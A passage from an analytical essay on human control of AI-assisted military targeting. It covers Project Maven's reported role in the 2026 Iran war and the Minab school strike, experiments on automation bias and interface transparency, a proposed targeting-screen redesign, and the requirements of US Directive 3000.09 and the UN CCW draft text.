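The catch rates are invented, and the real ones could be lower. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male will catch a woman listed by mistake but not the phone repairer. Having 20 minutes would not help a reviewer catch a wrong address if the only source available is the old database it came from.

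### Maven and the work of 2,000 people

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and the project led to the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. The system's best-known result comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people in a targeting cell performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where more than 2,000 staff supported the cell.

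This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it comes from comparing an exercise with a war, and it doesn't show how many of the proposed targets were correct. Air Force Times published figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. This kind of software changes quickly, so those figures may be out of date. They also measure Maven alone, whereas the Army has people check its labels.

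The number of staff affects how much time there is to think about each target. If 20 people did nothing but review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, there would be just under 10 minutes of staff time for each target. With 2,000 people, there would be 16 hours. Neither cell worked this way, since most of the 2,000 were presumably finding and moving information rather than checking targets. Still, a military that cuts staff and raises the number of targets uses up the time that the software saves.

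The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven's general role in the war is therefore fairly well documented, but its part in any particular strike is not. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was still unclear exactly how the military was using the system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how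 Maven had performed.

Reports differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times's account seems safer, because the number of targets struck that day does not show which program proposed them.

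### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same figures. It found that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

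The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had been inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed. By 2026 the school had its own website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was nevertheless on an American target list.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command has held it since. The UN mission's findings are therefore the main official ones the public can read. They deal more with who fired and whether the strike was lawful than with how the school became a target, and the evidence on that last question comes from a series of leaks.

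The leaks are most consistent about outdated data. In March, US officials told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and the targeting data out of date. The Los Angeles Times later learned that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, that tool was not linked to the military's official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

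The leaks also describe failures of human review. Target vetting, the military's procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

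AI's role in the strike is much less certain. Soon afterward, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. GZERO Media observed that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people working from old imagery.

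In October, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the internal review, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding.

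Semafor's and Bloomberg's sources may both be right. If so, the software passed on a false record and people believed it. A careful analyst with the same record and no AI could have made the same mistake, much as the planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did in 1999. Maven may have made the record look recently checked when nobody had checked it, or moved it into a strike plan too quickly for anyone to object. But no published evidence shows that the school would have been safe without Maven.

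### Pressure from the organisation

If Bloomberg's sources are right about overconfidence in Maven, that would be automation bias. Most of the other reported failures happened above the operator's level. An operator who trusted Maven exactly as much as it deserved still could not have read a note that was missing from the database, or consulted the military's civilian-harm specialists, who did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

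The Patriot crews were in a similar position in 2003 because their training and missing communications limited what they could question. In Iran the pressure seems to have come from the pace of the campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review each one. Commanders can count each evening how many targets they have struck, but they may not learn for months, or ever, how many were mistakes.

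Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, gave the Los Angeles Times an explanation that was less about technology. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The remarks are in some tension, since verification takes people who know how to do it. Together they suggest that the military gave fast software to a profession that already had too few people to verify intelligence.

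### Does speed erode legal judgement?

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argued in 2025 that the speed and scale of such systems erode the judgement that the law requires. A program can supply facts for judgements about individual attacks, but it can't make them routine, because they may depend on something true only of a single building on a particular morning.

As the number of proposed targets rises, each gets less attention. Kahn and colleagues count Dorsey and Bo among the scholars who warn that operators may come to accept the software's output passively. Striking more targets also produces more mistakes at the same error rate. A staff that is wrong about 2 per cent of its targets makes two mistakes if it strikes 100 and 260 if it strikes 13,000.

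Kahn and colleagues reply that people too readily blame the software for human error, except where procedures tell operators to follow it without thinking. That correction is fair, but the danger remains, because an army that buys software to go faster is likely to write procedures that favour speed.

AI targeting systems can give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such technology his people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. Taken literally, that means 18 minutes of analysis in ten hours of work. If software cut the gathering to 12 minutes per target, the commander could decide whether an analyst spent those ten hours on 20 targets, with the same 18 minutes of analysis for each, or on two targets, with nearly five hours for each.

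Software could also catch mistakes that people miss. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that a tool could automatically check against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The school in Minab had a website and a separate entrance, so it looks like an easy case for such a tool. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

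The reply shows what the systems could do, but the little evidence from Iran suggests that the time saved went mostly into striking more targets. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but supports this only with figures on speed and staffing. Shabibi argues there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a good objection to the advocates, though it doesn't show that Maven made things worse. Civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes a military carries out, where it strikes and how much harm its commanders will accept.

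### The records that would settle it

The Vincennes inquiry could reconstruct most of what happened because Aegis had recorded the tracks and many of the buttons that operators pressed. A single program in which people select a target, choose a weapon and order the strike could keep a much fuller record. For each proposal, investigators would need to know when it appeared, what data supported it and how old the data were, what else the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how it ended.

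Investigators would need records of rejected proposals as much as approved ones. If reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the list was nearly perfect or they were not properly reviewing it. An independent check of a random sample would show which. Investigators would also need the written orders, including any cut-off score, accepted error rate or limit on civilian deaths, to tell whether an approval reflected an officer's bias or a commander's decision. For Lavender, the orders and a few weeks of time-stamped approvals could largely resolve the dispute over the reported 20-second reviews.

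To compare Maven with earlier targeting methods, researchers would need the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, with and without the system, for similar kinds of target. That share should rise on the busiest days if Dorsey and Bo are right. The defenders' view implies that it should fall after the system arrives, and that reviewers should spend more time on each difficult target, which researchers could check in the logs. These comparisons all depend on someone finding out afterward what each strike hit. Lewis considers that check more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

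To judge human control at Minab, we would mainly need to know whether the school was already on a strike list before Maven recommended it, what the screen showed about the age of the data, whether anyone asked for vetting, and who received the warnings about old intelligence.

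## Designing the interface around the operator

The people who design a targeting screen decide whether it shows the age of its data, how to split the work between the operator and the software, what the operator sees first and how much effort a refusal takes. Researchers have tested many of these choices, though mostly on students and rarely with weapons.

### Dividing the work

Machines can watch many sensors for hours without tiring, calculate quickly and apply a rule the same way every time. People are better at noticing that something doesn't fit, using knowledge that nobody programmed in and judging what matters. Designers have listed the strengths of each in this way since the psychologist Paul Fitts published such a list in 1951. These lists go out of date as technology improves. Software can now recognise objects that only people could recognise in 1951, for example. The lists can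 also lead designers to assign tasks one by one, as if each had no effect on the others.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, propose a method for deciding how much of a job to automate. They divide the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage, then checks how those levels affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. After that, the designer considers how reliable the machine is and how serious a mistake would be.

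The levels come from the ten-level scale that Cummings and Guerlain also used. In the scale as Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce it, the computer gives no help at level 1, suggests one option at level 4, acts if the person approves at level 5, allows limited time for a veto at level 6 and ignores the person at level 10. A weapon can be highly automated at gathering information and barely automated at choosing a target.

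For an attack on a vehicle, the method might produce this division:

| Function | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watches every sensor and marks possible objects | Sets the search area and knows where the sensors can't see |
| Identification | Measures the object, compares it with known types and shows the evidence | Adds intelligence the machine lacks and makes the identification |
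| Legal judgement | Supplies facts, such as what stands nearby and how old each record is | Decides whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| Firing | Blocks any order outside preset limits, then guides the weapon | Gives the order |
| Aborting | Stops the attack if a preset condition occurs, such as someone walking into the area | Can stop the attack at any time for any reason |

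Under this division of control, firing requires both the person and the machine, but either can abort. That makes sense when the target is a parked vehicle, because the military can usually attempt a cancelled strike again. Against an incoming missile, a mistaken abort may be as deadly as a mistaken launch, so the automatic abort would need much narrower conditions.

Identification is the hardest function to divide between person and machine. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. If software both detects and identifies a vehicle, the person judging whether an attack would be legal knows the scene only through the software's labels. Automating identification therefore weakens that judgement, even if the designer leaves it entirely to a person.

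Sometimes no division of work between operator and machine is practical in real time. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives several reasons: an enemy may jam the communications, the weapon may have to respond too fast, or there may be more systems or information than people can handle. According to the paper, control set in advance may then be the only option. In such a case, the operator's display cannot make up for badly chosen limits.

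### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

When an operator has time to make a judgement, the display has to provide the information needed to make it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the US Army Research Laboratory's model of what to show. An "agent" here is software that pursues a goal with some independence. A display is transparent to the extent that it helps the operator understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

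The model has three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. At the first level, the display shows what the agent is doing and proposes to do. The second level adds its reasons and constraints, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. For example, a route planner might propose sending drone 2 by the northern route, explain that this avoids known air defences, and predict arrival in six minutes unless fog slows the drone.

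Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right ("correct use") and reject it when it is wrong ("correct rejection"). Both rates matter, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect rate of correct use but never rejects wrong advice. They don't expect transparency to increase trust. If the agent is unreliable, a good display should make the operator trust it less.

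They expected the extra information to add to the operator's workload. They thought an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. That would leave out what Article 36 asked for, the reason software suggested a target.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model in a simulation. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and an intelligent agent recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

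*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports the rates. The last column below combines them, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Correct use | Correct rejection | All decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
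| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good plans, but it led them to reject many more of the bad ones. Neither response time nor workload increased. The display named a specific weakness, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", so people knew where to look. The agent was also wrong far more often than any weapon a military would knowingly field, which gave people good reason to keep checking.

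Later experiments have been less encouraging about correct rejection. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The software's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. A fuller display increased correct use, sped up correct decisions and reduced the students' reported workload. But it did not improve correct rejection, and it made the students more inclined to agree with the software in general.

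A likely reason is how the software's mistakes appeared on the display, which graphed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the software had overlooked something, such as rain on the route, the graph lacked the symbol for rain. People had to notice that the symbol was missing, and Sharkey warns that fast thinking ignores absent evidence. The graph showed the software's faulty reasoning accurately but didn't point out the fault, as the fog statement did.

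In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations separately from the information behind them. Their 142 students decided faster and more accurately when the software recommended a vehicle. Extra information improved their accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. This counts against Sarter and Schroeder's advice that an imperfect aid should recommend nothing. But the recommendations also made the students worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. That is a serious problem in targeting, because a wrong record can look exactly like a correct one.

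Designers could also let operators ask for the fuller display. In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people did so on 41 per cent of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Neither having the choice nor seeing the fuller display all the time made people more accurate in these experiments, though an analysis that pooled them with the team's earlier work found that the permanent display improved accuracy and saved time.

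More information can also do harm. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with an agent's help. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reason for a change of route, such as dense fog, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed how long ago the report had come in. This result is a reason for caution about showing the age of data on targeting screens.

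These studies support giving an operator the reasons for a recommendation, and perhaps specific doubts about it. They don't show that transparency makes people good at catching errors. The participants in the recent experiments were mostly students, and they were choosing vehicles for missions rather than selecting targets.

### Explanations, confidence scores and forced checking

Research on explanations outside the military has had similar results. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, showing people evidence against a recommendation made them feel better informed and spend longer considering it, while in others it only added to their mental workload. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions. Puscas's UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*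 (2022) warns that dashboards meant to explain AI introduce complications that can compromise human control.

A confidence score is simpler, and the 2024 experiment with 131 students tested one. The software's advice came labelled as "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). Students who saw these ratings did no better overall than students who didn't. When the rating was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

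In McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of icing, pilots benefited from confidence information. However, the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is harder to use, because rejecting all of it would be worse than accepting all of it. A confidence score then helps only if it prompts the operator to make a check that can reveal something new.

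Forcing people to think before they accept a machine's advice has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though they still followed some of it.

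Participants most disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A military that chooses targeting software by asking operators which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that makes them check least.

In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgment. This also supports having operators decide before they see advice, although people who decide first can become attached to their own mistakes.

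Planted test cases are another kind of forced checking. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Test cases might help by making the things people are checking for less rare, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

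There seems to be no good evidence yet on planted cases in targeting. Planting a false target on a live screen is also dangerous, because someone might attack it. Replaying old cases during quiet periods would be safer, and operators could learn the right answer right after each one. But replays would mostly teach them about mistakes that someone had already thought of.

### When adding a person makes things worse

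All of this assumes that a person improves the result. The largest test of that assumption is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but reliable 0.23 standard deviations. They still did better than people without an AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

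The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

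Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. A 2026 report from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory also gives the objection some support. It found that people who left more of a task to automation scored higher, by about one point for each 10 per cent increase in use.

If a weapon identified targets better than its operators, an operator who overruled it at random would cause deaths. Cummings's case for certifying weapons beforehand is strongest in that situation. But accuracy on a fixed task is only part of an operator's job. Most of the experiments gave the person and the AI the same material, and few involved anything like the judgement that the law of armed conflict requires.

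Participants in Mercado's experiment had access to intelligence that the agent hadn't used. If they had always followed the agent's first choice, they would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions. With the fullest display, they were right in about 86 per cent because they could take that intelligence into account. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such source. The benefit of adding an operator therefore depends on what the operator can find out independently of the machine, and a designer can provide that information.

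### Redesigning one screen

A screen might list ten vehicles in order of priority. The top entry reads "missile launcher, 92%", with a small image beside it and a single "approve" button below. An operator can deal with an entry in about five seconds.

The times in this redesign are guesses, which a military would have to replace with measurements.

| Old screen | New screen | Human limit | Added time |
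|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | A map of all the candidates, with the time each will stay in reach | Taking the top item without comparing | 15 seconds |
| Label visible at once | The image alone, until the operator records an identification | Seeing what the label suggests | 20 seconds |
| "92%" | The software's record in similar conditions, and what it is unsure about here | Treating one number as a verdict | 5 seconds |
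| Small image | A wider view, with evidence for and against and a warning about old records | Overlooking what isn't shown | 25 seconds |
| "Approve" | Equally easy buttons to approve, reject or find out more; approval requires a source the software didn't use | Doing whatever takes least effort | 30 seconds |
| No view after approval | A live view and an abort button until impact | Missing a change in the scene | None before approval |

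The case for removing the ranking from the list of options rests mostly on reasoning and on Cummings and Guerlain's shaded options, and Gegoff's results count against it. A sensible compromise would be to keep recommendations for choosing a weapon, where a mistake wastes fuel or time, and drop them for choosing whom or what to attack.

Hiding the label at first has the best support, from studies by Buçinca and Agudo, though neither used military participants. Hiding it will not help if the image is too poor for anyone to identify the vehicle. The operator then needs a way to record "can't tell", which is useful to whoever reviews the attack.

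Mercado's results favour telling the operator about a specific doubt, such as smoke over the vehicle, and the 2024 experiment suggests that a score alone adds little. A record of past accuracy, such as "right in 46 of 50 checks in open desert, 12 of 20 in towns at dusk", would also help an operator judge how much to trust the system. Compiling that record requires somebody to find out what past strikes hit.

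The Navy's display programme after the Vincennes shootdown had already tried showing the evidence for and against an assessment. Wright's convoy experiment suggests that dating every record could cause confusion, so the new screen shows a warning only when a record is older than a set limit. This might avoid the problem, but it would need testing.

The annotation experiment is a reason to make rejecting no harder than approving, and Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation is a reason to make operators justify an approval. Requiring operators to check an independent source probably improves control the most. The check takes 30 seconds only if the source is close to hand, and may take an hour if someone has to send a drone to look.

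A live view and an abort button give the operator a chance to notice a child near the launcher after approval and abort the strike. They do not delay the launch, but the operator has to watch until impact instead of reviewing the next target.

Together the changes add 95 seconds, so each target takes 100 seconds instead of five. One operator could review 36 targets an hour rather than 720. A commander who still wants 720 an hour would need 20 operators. If the commander keeps one operator and the old quota, that operator will soon learn to click through the new screen without reading it.

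Some launchers will be within reach for only 30 seconds. The operator could still look at the image first and abort later, but couldn't consult another source. A commander would then have to make the main judgement earlier, when setting the limits.

A better screen also can't show information missing from the military's records. The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the target database, so the evidence panel would not have shown it. The warning about old records might not have appeared either, because later reviews could have made the record look current. To avoid this, the warning would have to depend on when somebody last checked the building against new evidence, which is harder to record honestly than the date of the last review.

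### Measuring control before a system enters service

Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control that a military could use as a checklist. The operator needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to act, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Boardman and McNeish treat each as a matter of degree. A developer can easily claim all six, so the military has to test for them with real operators.

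Asking operators whether they feel in control may be a misleading test of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a driving simulator, using questions based on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing. Twenty-four drivers overtook traffic on a two-lane road, and in every automated run the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene.

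In half of the automated runs, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the other half, the driver took full control whenever they turned the wheel hard enough. Drivers reacted faster to the failure when they shared the steering, and they kept a longer margin before a possible collision.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated their control, responsibility and understanding. Only one appeared as predicted. Drivers who fought the automation for the wheel more felt that the car understood them less, although it was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver. Contrary to prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one.

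The experiment tested 24 young people from one university community, so it could easily have missed some real links. The drivers also knew the system might fail, which makes them unlike a crew that has come to rely on it. Still, the Army laboratory's 2026 report also found that answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much people used the automation. Militaries should ask operators how a system feels to use but shouldn't treat the answers as proof of control.

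A more direct test is to seed a realistic stream of proposals with known errors and count how many the operators reject. Testers also have to count the good proposals rejected, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error. Some of the errors should be missing alerts, such as a family the software failed to mark, because people find these harder to notice than false alerts.

A convincing test of how often operators catch a machine's errors needs to include many errors. If operators catch 18 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent. If they catch 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. The errors also need to be as rare as they would be in service, or the test will keep operators unusually alert. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, testers need 20,000 proposals to include 200 errors. Most militaries would probably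 have to settle for a less precise estimate, or pool the results of many exercises.

The same trials should measure the software alone and the operators alone. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the combination resembles the bird experiment or the hotel reviews.

Testers can measure time to abort by changing the scene after approval, for instance by having a bus pull up beside the target. They should time from the bus's arrival until the weapon has turned away, not just until the operator presses the abort button. If an operator takes six seconds to notice the bus, four to decide and one to press the button, and the weapon takes another five to respond, the total is 16 seconds. If the bus arrives in the last 16 seconds of flight, the operator can't abort in time, even if the button is clearly marked.

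A third measure is what operators know about the scene. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose work Bhaskara reviews, paused a simulation and asked people what a robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People answered the questions about reasons and outcomes best when the display included predictions. When it also showed information about uncertainty, the advantage was no longer clear, although such information had helped people reject bad plans in Mercado's experiment. A display can evidently improve one measure and not another, so testers need to use more than one measure.

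For targeting, testers could blank the screen just after the operator approves an attack and ask how many people were near the truck, what stood behind the wall, which source supported the label and how old it was. Good answers wouldn't prove that the operator had used the information, but an operator who can't say what was behind the wall is unlikely to have considered it before approving the attack.

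## What American policy and the United Nations text require

Militaries can test whether their operators catch a machine's mistakes, but no treaty obliges them to. The most detailed rules so far are a United States directive, which covers only that country's weapons, and a non-binding set of "elements" that the parties to a United Nations convention agreed on in September 2026. Both call for human judgement, but neither specifies how much of it an operator must be able to exercise.

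### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments, ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision. The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

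The directive avoids the word "control" on purpose. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its proposals by reflex, and so exercises little or no judgement. A commander may also judge a situation carefully and then use a weapon that nobody steers, as when a ship's captain decides that the threat of missiles justifies switching on an automatic gun. What is "appropriate" varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and a person need not approve each attack. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief.

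The objection to "control" is good, and Roff and Moyes had made much the same point. But they wanted someone to exercise legal judgement over each attack, whereas the directive leaves that question to the department. A flexible standard makes sense for a policy that covers everything from torpedoes to drones, but hardly any practice clearly falls below it. If an American commander thought 20 seconds per target was appropriate, nothing in the phrase itself would prove the commander wrong.

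The directive's other requirements are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators and commanders must learn what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or prompt the operator for further input.

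These rules address much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. Realistic tests would have included crowded friendly air traffic, and proper training would have covered the software's tendency to report missiles that weren't there. But a duty to train people "adequately" does not by itself guarantee more hours of training. Hawley still called the training of Patriot crews too short in 2017, five years after the directive came out.

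Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for appropriate judgement and that plans for testing and training are adequate.

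The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so these officials might never review a new weapon of Patriot's type. The exemption reflects how long militaries have used such defences, but the operators of these systems have the least time to think. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is an internal order, a secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress.

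### A text that any state could block

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be binding.

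The group works by consensus, so it can adopt a text only if no party objects. This keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, and rules without them would not cover many of the states that build these weapons. But it gives the most power to whichever state wants the weakest rules, especially on the last day, when the others must choose between a weaker text and none.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, collected proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. A Harpy searching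 for radars would therefore count, even though people have programmed it to search for a particular kind of radar.

The draft's main provision on people is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with the law. This joins the American word to the campaigners' word and adds a qualifier that does the same work as "appropriate" in the directive. The draft goes on to list what states should do about it:

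- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself;
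- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

By limiting how long a weapon searches, a commander can greatly reduce the danger of a mistaken attack without anyone having to catch the mistake in the last few seconds. Suppose a weapon mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a troop carrier, and 30 buses an hour pass through its search area. The chance that it attacks at least one bus is about 3 per cent in a one-hour search and about 50 per cent in a 24-hour search with the same traffic.

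The words "and/or" weaken the deactivation requirement. A weapon that nobody can recall would meet the requirement as long as it destroyed itself when its time ran out. Self-destruction protects people who come across the weapon the next day, but not a family that drives into the area ten minutes after launch. Sharkey's fifth condition is much stricter because it requires a quick way for a person to suspend or abort the attack.

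Other parts of the draft deal with the psychology of operators. States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", train people in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft uses "should" rather than "must" for all of these duties. It is still considerable progress, because a decade earlier diplomats had mostly discussed whether a person was in the loop, and the draft also covers what that person might fail to notice.

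### The final week

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) judged the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep the detail of the measures on judgement and control. It also objected that the draft no longer limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects become military only through their use. A civilian bus borrowed by soldiers may be a lawful target while they are on board, but the weapon could strike after they have returned it.

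The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one of the sessions, records delegates arguing over single words in the paragraphs on testing, training and bias. Australia wanted to restore "realistic" before "simulations", while Britain thought simulations would not always be necessary. Several delegations wanted to qualify "predictable" with "adequately" or "sufficiently".

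Ukraine proposed changing "should" to "must" in the paragraphs on bias, arguing that the law already requires reducing bias as a precaution. That seems right, at least for automation bias, because a check by someone who has stopped looking does little to verify a target. Other delegations suggested moving the duties on bias into other paragraphs. Britain welcomed an American suggestion that, in its view, clarified how automation bias relates to accountability.

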